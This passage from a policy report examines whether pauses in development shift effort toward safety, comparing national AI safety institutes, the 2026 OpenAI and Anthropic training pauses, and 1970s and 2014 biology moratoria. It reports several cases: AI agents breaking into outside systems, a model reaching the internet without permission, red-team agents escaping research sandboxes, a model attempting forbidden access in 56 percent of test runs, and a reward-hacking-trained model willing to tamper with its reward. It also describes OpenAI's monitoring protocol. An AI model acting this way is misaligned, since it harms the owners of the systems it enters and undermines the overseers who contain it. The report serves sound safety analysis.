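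Authorised money becomes available only if Congress passes a separate spending law. A few weeks earlier, another House committee had approved a spending bill that would cut a group of science agencies, including NIST, by 31 percent, as Mondaq's *A Bipartisan Bright Spot* (2026) reported. In mid-November the whole US government was still running on a stopgap spending law that would expire on 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Stopgaps usually continue the previous year's amounts, which would again give the centre about $10 million a year.

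### Why the British institute kept growing

Both institutes outlasted the governments that founded them. Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, and Trump replaced Biden six months later. The American centre shared several of the features that might have protected the British institute.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget in 2026 | £66 million (about $88 million) | Up to $10 million |
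| Length of funding | Several years | One year at a time |
| Own founding law | No | No, though a House committee has approved one |
| Tests models before release | Yes | Yes |
| Head of the institute | Interim director | Acting director |
| Publishes research | Yes, but keeps much of it private | Stopped in 2026 |

Neither institute has a founding law, so that can't explain the difference between them. Access to unreleased models can't explain it either, although the British institute has had unusually good access. It was the only government body outside the United States to test Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, and it published its findings six days after the company announced the model. Both institutes also hired experienced people from the laboratories. In 2024 the American institute's head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI.

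The remaining factor is how much money a government commits, and for how long. When the institute launched in 2023, Sunak promised to invest in AI safety for the rest of the decade, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The Star puts the institute's total government backing at £360 million, more than five years of funding at the current rate. A researcher thinking of leaving a laboratory can join the institute without wondering whether it will exist next year.

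The institute can also pay more than the civil service usually does. At the top of its scale, a technical allowance of about £70,000 nearly doubles the base salary. The American bill would cap the number of "critical technical experts" the centre can hire. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove this cap too, but again withdrew it.

But long-term funding may be a result of political support rather than its cause. Britain has a reason to keep paying that has little to do with how worried its voters are. Most of the leading AI companies are American, and the institute lets Britain see their models early and influence what they do. techUK calls it one of the country's most credible contributions to AI internationally. The US government can get the companies' attention without a large institute because they are on its territory. Business support alone was not enough, since OpenAI had also asked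 American policymakers to give the centre more money.

Two countries are too few to separate these explanations. Still, the British case counts against the simple prediction that effort disappears with the attention that produced it. Once public attention had led to the institute's founding, the institute had staff, a budget and allies with their own reasons for keeping it. In the United States, attention returned in 2026 but the budget did not change.

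### Would the staff have worked on safety anyway?

The British institute's growth exaggerates the growth in safety effort if it hired people who would have done similar work elsewhere, which this report earlier called moved effort. This is quite likely for some of its leaders, since Leung had run OpenAI's governance team and the chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

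The pay probably makes this more common. Technical staff below the senior leaders earn at most £145,000, and The Star reports that many gave up packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. People who accept such a large pay cut to study AI's dangers must already have cared about them, so many would presumably have found another safety job. However, if the institute persuades an engineer to stop making models more capable, safety research gains a person and capability research loses one. Davies, for example, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard, and the effect of his choice depends on what he would have worked on there.

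Other recruits are easier to count as additions to the field, since few of them would otherwise have worked for an AI safety non-profit. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Policy and operations staff came from the prime minister's office, the security services and start-ups.

Hiring from other safety employers can still add people to the field, because those employers may replace the staff they lose with newcomers. Suppose the institutes hired 100 technical staff, 60 of them from other safety jobs, and the old employers filled half of those 60 jobs with people new to the field. The field would then gain 70 people, made up of the 40 institute hires who were new to safety and the 30 replacements. Junior jobs were the easiest to refill because there were plenty of candidates, and MATS turned away most of its applicants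 in 2023. Senior researchers were much harder to replace, since the field's greatest shortage was of experienced supervisors.

Moving to the institute can also change what a researcher achieves in the same hours. Researchers there can test models from competing companies before release, consult the intelligence agencies and publish results that a company might prefer to keep quiet. But they have no regulatory power. The Star reports that they don't learn how companies train their best models, although the institute says it has privileged access to the companies' development methods. A researcher who tests safeguards against hackers can probably achieve more at the institute, but one who wants to change how a frontier model learns its goals may achieve more at the company that trains it.

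It is easier to judge whether the institute's money is new to safety research than whether its people are. Without the institute, the Treasury would hardly have given £66 million a year to alignment charities. The institute's computing power is also new to the field. It has priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion, and the chips it uses are taken from other British science rather than from other safety researchers.

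## The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Over the following months, both companies slowed parts of their development. Unlike the events of 2023, these pauses give some evidence of how laboratories use their staff and computing power when training stops. But most of them came during a scandal, so the effects of the delay are hard to separate from those of the attention the scandal drew.

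### What stopped and what kept running

Most of the halts affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. Developers call each task, with its software and scoring rules, an environment.

| When (2026) | Company | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI | RL training on models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned RL run, until 28 August | Smaller training runs, other research, customer products |
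| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments, for several weeks; cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Other RL environments |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | RL training and internal use of its frontier models | Tests of its own security |
| From November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Smaller-scale research |

OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused RL on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The two reasons were the attack on Hugging Face and Astra, an unreleased model that OpenAI thought might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports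 that the large run restarted on 28 August, with some smaller experimental runs still on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that work on customer products continued in the meantime.

OpenAI's second pause was wider but shorter. It began after a research model got onto the internet without permission in September. The company announced on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying RL training and internal use of its frontier models had restarted that day.

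Anthropic's August halts were narrower, and most of its RL was running again by the end of the month, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Its longest delay was to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from huge amounts of data. On 30 November its chief executive, Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with safety progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

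These pauses were closer to conditional than fixed-length, since the companies meant to restart once they met a safety requirement. But each wrote its own requirement and decided when it had met it.

The delays were also small compared with the speed of development. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If a laboratory stopped for six weeks and then worked at twice its old speed, it would take six more weeks to get as far as it would have at the old speed without stopping. Anthropic didn't stop completely, either. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledges smaller-scale research will make up for some of the delay.

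### Engineers who moved before the pause

The clearest figure for moved staff is the roughly 150 product engineers whom Anthropic assigned to security, reliability and privacy. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported this together with the August pause, but the pause did not prompt it. Anthropic dates the effort to early April, more than three months before the July disclosures. Its security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic had just developed Mythos, a model valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its staff were using far more AI agents than before.

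Some researchers at Anthropic temporarily left pretraining and RL to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Anthropic required each team to meet strict criteria before its members could return to their old work, and most teams had done so by early summer.

Neither the August pause nor the public alarm can have caused this move to security work. If anything, the extra security work slowed product development, because the product developers were busy with it.

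The move was large for a company with only 40 technical safety staff in the 2025 head count of the field. If all 150 engineers stayed for three months, they did about 38 person-years of work. Anthropic could act so quickly because it didn't have to hire any of them, but it planned from the start to send them back. Some of their work, such as making services more reliable or protecting customers' privacy, has little to do with preventing a catastrophe.

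Security work limits what a thief or a misbehaving model can reach. For example, Anthropic reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Alignment research tries to produce a model that doesn't misbehave. Anthropic likewise writes that containment and monitoring catch dangerous actions but don't address why a model took them.

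Laboratories may also have to repeat much of their security work with each generation of models, because a stronger model will presumably find flaws that its predecessor missed. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and they succeeded by finding previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training. METR and Redwood Research found other weaknesses in a separate review. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. A better understanding of why models cheat could last longer than these fixes.

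### A month spent repairing environments

Anthropic's work in the same month was much closer to alignment research. By the spring it was creating RL environments faster than it could check them, and a model trained in a faulty environment can learn to earn its reward without doing the task. In April Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. One group rebuilt the system, while the people responsible for individual environments tested and repaired them. They flagged problems in more than 10 percent of the environments in use.

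The freeze probably increased safety effort. People who could no longer make other changes to the environments had time to fix them. The freeze happened without an incident or a public announcement, so attention is a less likely explanation than it is for the companies' actions in August. But Anthropic described the freeze only after its July incidents, when it had good reason to show that it had been careful earlier. It also admits that reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings and that faulty environments still got through.

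Anthropic has since tested how much such faults matter by training a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, this model was willing to attack outside systems and tamper with its own reward, and it behaved worse than any publicly available model that Anthropic tested. The company concludes that a lot of cheating during training can make a model willing to do serious harm to complete a task.

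This experiment is relevant to Belrose's argument that alignment research needs feedback from real models. It required training a large model, so a ban on all large training runs could have stopped it. A ceiling at the level of the strongest existing model, like the one in the 2023 pause letter, would have allowed it.

### OpenAI's monitoring and its tests

OpenAI's most measurable change was in computing power. Its new monitoring system inspects a model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are supposed to stop the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI previously focused this kind of monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, but now requires it for all reinforcement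 learning training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and whenever Astra uses tools.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much compute as running the monitored models. That is much less than a fifth of the company's total compute. If running those models took up a quarter of the total, for example, the monitoring would use about 5 percent, the same share that goes to safety research at full speed in Gan's model.

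However, Gan's 5 percent pays for research, which adds to knowledge, while most of the monitoring just makes today's models less dangerous to run. The effort spent on monitoring also depends on how much the models run, so it falls when a laboratory stops training and testing frontier models and rises again after the pause.

The pauses probably interrupted safety research too. OpenAI's first halt covered frontier models that could execute code in its research clusters, and alignment experiments often require that. The company prioritized safety and alignment work as it moved research to more secure systems, but many Astra workloads of all kinds were still waiting in mid-August. The September pause stopped internal use of frontier models, except presumably for the security tests. In 2023, Belrose had worried that a pause would leave researchers with nothing stronger than GPT-4. Some of OpenAI's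 safety researchers may have temporarily lost access even to existing models.

OpenAI also began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. The requirement resembles what engineers call a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough to operate. It could increase alignment research more than a security requirement would, because an expensive training run would have to wait for the researchers' results. But OpenAI's August post doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, and a company in a hurry could accept weaker evidence.

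Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on some of OpenAI's own tests. In one based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to get into forbidden systems in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. But OpenAI attributes Astra's alignment to several long-running projects, so a two-week pause can't explain most of the improvement.

Little information is available about how much extra money went into safety. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, about the size of the AI Safety Fund that four companies announced in 2023. OpenAI says its security work as a whole came at great cost but gives no figure. Neither company said in its August posts how it used the chips reserved for the paused runs, which is the most important factor in Gan's model.

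### The larger move in November

Anthropic's November delay came with a bigger shift towards safety. UA.News reported that dozens of engineers had already moved from capability research to teams working on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 other employees were moving. Together they would equal more than a tenth of the whole field in the 2025 head count. They also add new effort, since they previously did other work, and their departure should slow capability research. There are no figures for how many went to alignment rather than security, but security probably took a good share of the time, since the company also reported fixing more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

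*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's account, in which Anthropic first decided that its next models needed a higher standard of security and alignment, then delayed pretraining to have time to meet it. The same decision seems to explain both the delay and the extra staff. The delay still made it easier to reassign staff, because engineers who would have worked on pretraining had less to do until January. If they go back to capability work then, as many of the staff reassigned in April presumably did, safety work will have gained only several months of their time, but if they stay, the six-week delay will have come with a lasting increase in safety effort.

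Anthropic also announced an experimental waiting period, which Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research on making future models more capable. If safety researchers can use the model during that time, they will have a two-week head start with the best available tool. The waiting period delays only one kind of research and doesn't require anyone to stop training.

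### Safety researchers who left OpenAI

OpenAI was losing safety staff while it expanded its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that by mid-August its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and two other prominent safety staff had recently left. Around the beginning of October, the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

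OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about why the company fired them. OpenAI says they broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) gives the company's full statement. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about its secret model designs. The three had warned colleagues that some new designs could make AI systems harder to understand and control.

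Neither side gives the pause as the reason for the firings, so they are not evidence that slowing down drives safety staff away. But they did reduce the effort available for monitoring OpenAI's models, which all three researchers worked on and which OpenAI was treating as urgent. Korbak and Balesni were also lead authors on an influential paper about monitoring models by reading their written reasoning, according to a comment quoted in the blogger Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

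If the three find other safety jobs, the size of the field won't change, but they will probably have less access to unreleased models than they did at OpenAI. Their former colleagues may also become more careful about discussing problems with outsiders. Neither company's posts on the summer pauses give figures for safety hiring, so it is impossible to tell whether new recruits made up for the people who left.

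Outside organisations provided some extra scrutiny. Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access to its systems similar to that of its own employees, and OpenAI ran a trial with researchers from METR and Redwood. These people already worked on AI safety, so the field gained no staff. The access may still have made them more productive, because they could examine systems they had never been able to see.

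### What advocates wanted the time for

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the possibility that AI will soon automate AI research. They wrote that the world may need to buy time to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. Safety research was only part of what they wanted the time for, as in the 2023 pause letter.

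In his first essay on pacing, in September, Amodei called for slower development so that safety measures could catch up. He also argued that current models make safety research far more productive. If he is right, safety researchers can get more done in a month of delay now than they could have in 2023. That would also weaken the objection that a pause leaves them without good tools.

But the same models speed up capability research. METR's researchers believe AI accounts for much of Anthropic's faster development. So better tools give safety research an advantage only if safety researchers can use them more than capability researchers can, which is roughly the aim of the 14-day waiting period. The AI Futures Project's proposed limit on AI doing AI research deals with the same problem.

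A company that halts only some of its work, such as a large training run, could also move some of the engineers and chips to safety while still earning money from customers. Anthropic's pause in April is an example, although most of the people it freed came from product development. But the freed resources could just as easily go to smaller capability experiments or to serving customers.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, saw the August pause as a good sign. She argued that pacing means laboratories giving themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than delaying for a fixed period. On that view, announcing the exact number of weeks in advance would be odd, and Amodei set only a minimum.

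### The arguments against slowing

Anthropic itself had argued that a pause by a single company could reduce safety overall if other developers did not pause too, which is one of the main arguments against such a pause. It had once promised to stop training powerful models if it could no longer control them, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Safety effort might rise at the company that paused, but a less careful rival could be the first to build a dangerous system.

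Amodei still opposes a complete halt to AI development, which he calls infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not reach powerful AI first and because AI's benefits are so great. He says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is therefore a large part of the lead that any one company could give up.

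Others opposed even a slower pace. NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings* lists Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta among those who want to continue at full speed. The opposition looked weak for one day in September, when the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. But other forces were still pushing for acceleration, as Cheng (2026) pointed out in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*.

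OpenAI described its September pause as a competitive disadvantage and called for common industry standards, so that companies that take more time over safety don't lose out to faster ones. Investors did not seem alarmed by Anthropic's delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced it, less than two weeks after the company went public. One day's trading can't show what caused the rise, and shareholders might react differently to a delay of two years. But there was no sign of a loss of investment, which could force a company to cut its safety staff.

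Mowshowitz criticised Anthropic from the other direction in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objecting to what he calls the operational excellence theory of alignment, the belief that competent work and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. He agrees that such work solves most of the problems with today's systems, but considers Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for superintelligence. If he is right, a company could move hundreds of people into security and monitoring and still make little progress on the most dangerous part of the problem.

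### From a few weeks to a long pause

A large laboratory can evidently move many people to safety work within weeks or months. But nothing that happened in 2026 tests whether a long pause would attract new researchers, because eleven days is too short even to advertise a job and interview candidates.

The kind of work that increased also depended on what the companies had to do before they could resume. After agents had broken out of their test systems, the obvious requirements were better containment and monitoring, and most of the known effort went into those. A longer pause with a demanding alignment requirement could move people to different problems. But it might not, because engineers can close a security hole in days, while nobody knows how long it would take to find a reliable alignment method.

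Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic with a laboratory that faced the same public alarm but kept training would help separate the effect of the pauses from the effect of the alarm. If that laboratory had moved just as many people to safety, the pauses would probably have made little difference. The comparison requires staff and compute figures that laboratories rarely publish. The best substitute is Anthropic's April freeze, which covered one part of the company's training for about a month.

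A pause at a single company could lead people to overestimate or underestimate how much effort a general pause would bring into safety research. In September, OpenAI's rivals were still training their models, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to finish its security work quickly but also limited how many people it could spare from capability research. A general pause would weaken both effects.

Anthropic's engineers could accept a few months of security work knowing their old jobs were waiting. In a pause of several years, many of those jobs would disappear, and the engineers would have to choose between safety research, work on existing products and leaving the company.

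## Two moratoria in biology: recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research

Two cases in biology show what scientists do when their work has to stop, and both restrictions lasted longer than the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. In 1974 a group of American scientists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain genetic engineering experiments, and strict rules on such work lasted until the end of 1978. In 2014 the US government stopped new funding for research that could make certain viruses more dangerous, and didn't resume it for three years. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists the genetic engineering case among several in which people held back a valuable technology because of concerns about safety or ethics.

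### A request to stop

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning an experiment that would put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack phoned him to object. Berg postponed that part of the experiment and asked Pollack to help him organise a conference on the hazards of tumour viruses, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Fredrickson became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, in 1975.

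At the January 1973 conference, scientists were already worried that safety would compete with research for money. Francis Black of Yale warned that precautions would inevitably reduce the number of grants, as *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, replied that the National Cancer Institute had to either pay for safety or declare the viruses harmless.

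By 1974 a newly discovered enzyme had made it much easier to join DNA from different sources. That July a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. The voluntary pause was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the new molecules from spreading.

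Newspapers paid little attention to recombinant DNA until the following spring, according to Time's *Doomsday*. The first months of the moratorium are therefore a rare example of slower research without much public alarm, although many of the scientists were worried.

### Building a bacterium that couldn't escape

Before the moratorium, molecular biologists put little effort into containing what they worked on. Fredrickson describes laboratories where people handled viruses on open benches and sucked cultures into glass tubes by mouth, with only a cotton plug for protection. Many had little training in handling dangerous microbes and worried more about competing laboratories. The safety work that followed was therefore probably a response to the moratorium and the concern behind it, not work biologists would have done then anyway.

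Roy Curtiss, a geneticist at the University of Alabama, was one of the first to respond. A month after the request, he sent a 16-page memorandum to Berg's committee and hundreds of other biologists. He promised to stop his experiments on new combinations of bacterial genes and not to start any with animal viruses. He also argued that some of the restrictions should be tighter.

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether the pause should end. If all of them stayed for the full three and a half days, they spent about two person-years of work, not counting preparation. Three panels were supposed to draft safety rules beforehand, but the panel on animal viruses misunderstood the schedule, arrived without a draft, and wrote one the night before the conference began.

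The most useful new safety work at Asilomar was on biological containment, the use of organisms that can't survive outside the laboratory. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, led a session on it on the second day. By the next morning, specialists in lambda, a virus that infects bacteria and can carry DNA into them, had designed a safer version of the virus. Curtiss proposed turning the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* into a mutant that would destroy itself if it escaped, and he volunteered to build it, according to Time's *Making a Safer Microbe*.

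The participants had good reason to put effort into containment, because the rules they were writing would let them resume their experiments if they could contain them. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sorted experiments into four levels of risk, with matching precautions. To copy random pieces of mammal DNA in bacteria, for example, researchers needed a moderately secure laboratory and a combination of bacterium and DNA carrier that had been shown to grow poorly outside the laboratory. For some experiments with virus DNA, a safer organism would also let them use a less secure laboratory. Secure laboratories were scarce, so such an organism could save a scientist a long wait. The most dangerous experiments, such as those with toxin genes, had to wait for better containment.

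The NIH turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment (P1 to P4) and three of biological containment (EK1 to EK3). *Process for transducing Escherichia coli K12 χ1776*, a later patent, reports that the NIH accepted Curtiss's strain, χ1776, for experiments that required EK2. The ordinary laboratory strain, K-12, could already survive no more than 48 hours in the human gut. Curtiss's version had several extra defects that prevented it from building its cell wall or copying its DNA outside controlled laboratory conditions.

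Curtiss applied for a patent on his modified bacteria in September 1976, 19 months after Asilomar (*Modified Microorganisms and Method of Preparing and Using Same*, front page). Another group had published safer versions of the lambda carrier that February. These projects are some of the best evidence that a conditional pause gives people a reason to do safety work. Most of the effort was new in the sense used earlier, since people like Curtiss had previously been doing the kind of research that the moratorium restricted.

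But the whole field could resume its work without most biologists doing any safety research. The participants at Asilomar agreed to make safer organisms freely available, so once Curtiss had built his strain, other laboratories only had to ask for it. This was an efficient way to meet the requirement.

### Measuring the danger

A disabled strain is most useful if the ordinary strain is dangerous, and in 1975 nobody knew whether it was. Berg and colleagues wrote that little was known about how well laboratory bacteria survived in nature, and even less about whether foreign DNA would help or harm them. They wanted research on both questions to have high priority. They noted that molecular biologists didn't usually do such experiments and would need to work with specialists in infection and ecology.

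The rules gave individual laboratories less reason to do this research. A biologist with a suitable disabled organism could start an experiment as soon as the laboratory met the other conditions, while one who measured the danger could only hope the results would eventually persuade the NIH to relax the rules for everyone.

Some relevant evidence was already available at Asilomar, where two British scientists, Ephraim Anderson and William Smith, presented experiments suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids, small rings of DNA, to other gut bacteria. The participants had little time to consider the implications. Fredrickson later wrote that the people who drafted the NIH guidelines should have consulted more experts on infection, who understood how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic.

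Those experts had more influence at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, which brought together old and new evidence on the bacteria. Afterward, scientists no longer saw a serious risk that K-12 could be converted into a dangerous gut microbe. Curtiss, who had asked for tighter restrictions in 1974, also came to regard experiments with K-12 as harmless and called for easier rules, according to the National Library of Medicine.

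Two NIH scientists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, planned a more direct test. They would put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into *E. coli* and see whether the bacteria could infect mice with it. Opponents of the research sued to stop them in May 1977, and a court did not reject the request until March 1978. In results published in 1979, mice that swallowed bacteria carrying the virus's DNA did not become infected. Brenner later argued that a virus's genes are safer in *E. coli* than in the virus itself, according to the Lasker Foundation's *Sydney Brenner*.

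Biologists' early safety work therefore went largely into protecting against a bacterium that was probably already harmless. This was still a sensible precaution in 1975, and it allowed research to continue. But if the rules had also rewarded laboratories for measuring the hazard, biologists might have learned sooner how little protection they needed.

### Two years to change the rules

The rules loosened slowly despite good evidence. The NIH's advisory committee began to revise the guidelines in January 1977, only seven months after their release, but the new version didn't take effect until 2 January 1979. It exempted many experiments and greatly reduced the precautions for K-12, according to *Excerpt from Donald S. Fredrickson's diary*. Today, most experiments with K-12 don't need approval from a university's biosafety committee, as the University of Utah explains to its researchers.

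Much of the delay came from politics. Newspapers published alarming stories after Asilomar, and residents and officials in several university towns debated whether to allow the research. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate it. The NIH held public hearings and collected comments, then its parent department reviewed the new rules and held another hearing. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson, the NIH director, also blames his own agency for issuing the guidelines without a proper procedure for changing them.

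These events partly support Belrose's prediction that politics would decide when an AI pause ended. Politics delayed the process a lot, but evidence about the bacteria still shaped the result. Under a conditional AI pause, a similar delay would weaken a company's incentive to pay for safety research.

Public attention and the restrictions also had different effects on safety work. The restrictions gave Curtiss and the lambda specialists a reason to develop safer organisms, and these scientists started before newspapers took much interest. Public attention later led to hearings, draft laws and a lawsuit against an important safety experiment. It may have brought money and recruits, but it also took up a lot of the time of the people who administered the rules.

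The voluntary part of the system might not have lasted without government action. By the spring of 1976, the Asilomar agreements were having less influence on scientists, and some communities were threatening to regulate or ban the research themselves. Fredrickson thought further delay in issuing national guidelines would have made both problems worse.

### The funding pause of 2014

Gain-of-function research gives a microbe new or stronger abilities. Scientists might do this to study how a virus could start to spread between people, for example. The research made headlines in 2012, after two groups altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. Akst reports in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* that scientists then observed a moratorium on H5N1 research for about a year.

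According to NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014), the government stopped new federal funding for some virus research in October 2014, after a series of safety incidents at its own laboratories. The pause covered projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading among them through the air. SARS and MERS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses.

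The NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might affect and wrote to ask the scientists in charge whether it applied to their work. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) said that the number could change as the NIH discussed the experiments with them. Francis Collins, the NIH's director, later said that 21 projects had been halted and that the agency had allowed ten of them to go ahead.

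The Congressional Research Service noted that the pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy on such research. Officials commissioned Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, to assess the risks and benefits, while a federal biosecurity board drafted recommendations and the National Research Council organised public consultations. BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014) reported that the process should end in 2015. The process ended on 19 December 2017, when the NIH lifted the pause (NIH, 2017).

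Under the new policy, a panel reviews proposed research that is likely to make a potential pandemic microbe more dangerous, before HHS decides whether to fund it. The panel considers, among other things, whether the laboratory can do the work safely and whether a safer method could answer the same question.

The pause produced some safety effort, since consultants, officials and advisers spent years assessing the risks. But it gave the affected scientists little reason to do any themselves. In 1975 a biologist could resume work by using a safer organism. In 2015 a virologist who invented a safer way to study flu might have persuaded the NIH that the new project fell outside the pause, but could not have ended the pause itself. Arguing for an exemption was usually more promising.

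The pause also gave these scientists no money for safety research, and the government did not set aside the withheld grant money for work on laboratory safety. This resembles the version of Gan's pause in which an AI laboratory stops capability research and none of the freed compute goes to safety. The government did spend new money on safety through the assessment, but the money funded analysis by outsiders rather than experiments by the scientists whose work had stopped.

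Five days after the announcement, some affected scientists told the federal biosecurity board that the pause had halted important public health research, and one thought it had come at potentially the worst time, according to KCUR's *Scientists Fight For Superbug Research As U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014). They had an interest in getting their grants back, and it was too early to know whether laboratories would leave the field. Still, three years is a long wait for a laboratory that depends on grants. A doctoral student whose project stopped in 2014 would probably have needed another topic, and in an academic laboratory the easiest would usually have been another question about viruses rather than one about biosafety.

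### Why the responses differed

| | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function |
|---|---|---|
| Who stopped the work | Scientists, voluntarily | The US government, by withholding grants |
| Length | Seven months, then strict rules until the end of 1978 | Three years and two months |
| What allowed work to resume | Safety rules, with safer organisms for riskier experiments | A new government policy, or an exemption |
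| Who did most of the safety work | The affected scientists and, later, experts on infection | Officials, advisers and consultants |
| What public money paid for | The conferences, the NIH's oversight and its risk studies | The risk-benefit assessment and the policy process |

The clearest difference is that scientists in the 1970s knew what kind of safety work would help them resume research, while those affected by the 2014 pause didn't know what standard the government would adopt, so they could hardly start to meet it. An AI pause that ended when officials finished a review would probably have the same problem, even if the review was thorough.

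Who imposed the pause may also have mattered. The biologists at Asilomar were partly trying to keep control of their own research. On the third evening, lawyers warned them about lawsuits and government regulation, and Fredrickson writes that the warnings made the biologists more determined to reach an agreement. Gain-of-function researchers whose grants the government had already stopped had less reason to show that they could regulate themselves.

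However, it was also easier to replace a dangerous method with a safer one in recombinant DNA research than in gain-of-function research. Most biologists who joined DNA from different organisms didn't need the bacterium holding it to survive in a sewer, so Curtiss could disable the bacterium without spoiling their experiments. A virologist who wants to know whether a flu virus could spread between mammals may need to work with one that does. Even with a clear safety standard in 2014, virologists might not have been able to build an equivalent of χ1776.

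AI developers can often add monitoring without making a model much less useful, as OpenAI did in 2026, though the monitoring used extra compute. But if the danger comes from a model's general ability to plan and solve problems, removing the danger would also remove most of what customers pay for. Researchers are more likely to work on meeting a safety requirement when they can see a way to do so and still have the technology they want.

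The moratorium of 1974 lasted only about a month longer than the six-month pause proposed in 2023. In that time biologists agreed on provisional safety rules, and the day after the conference the NIH adopted them for the laboratories it funded. This supports the Future of Life Institute's hope that a short pause would give competitors time to coordinate. But the detailed guidelines took another 16 months, and the disabled strain took about as long.

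### Studying the danger during the pause

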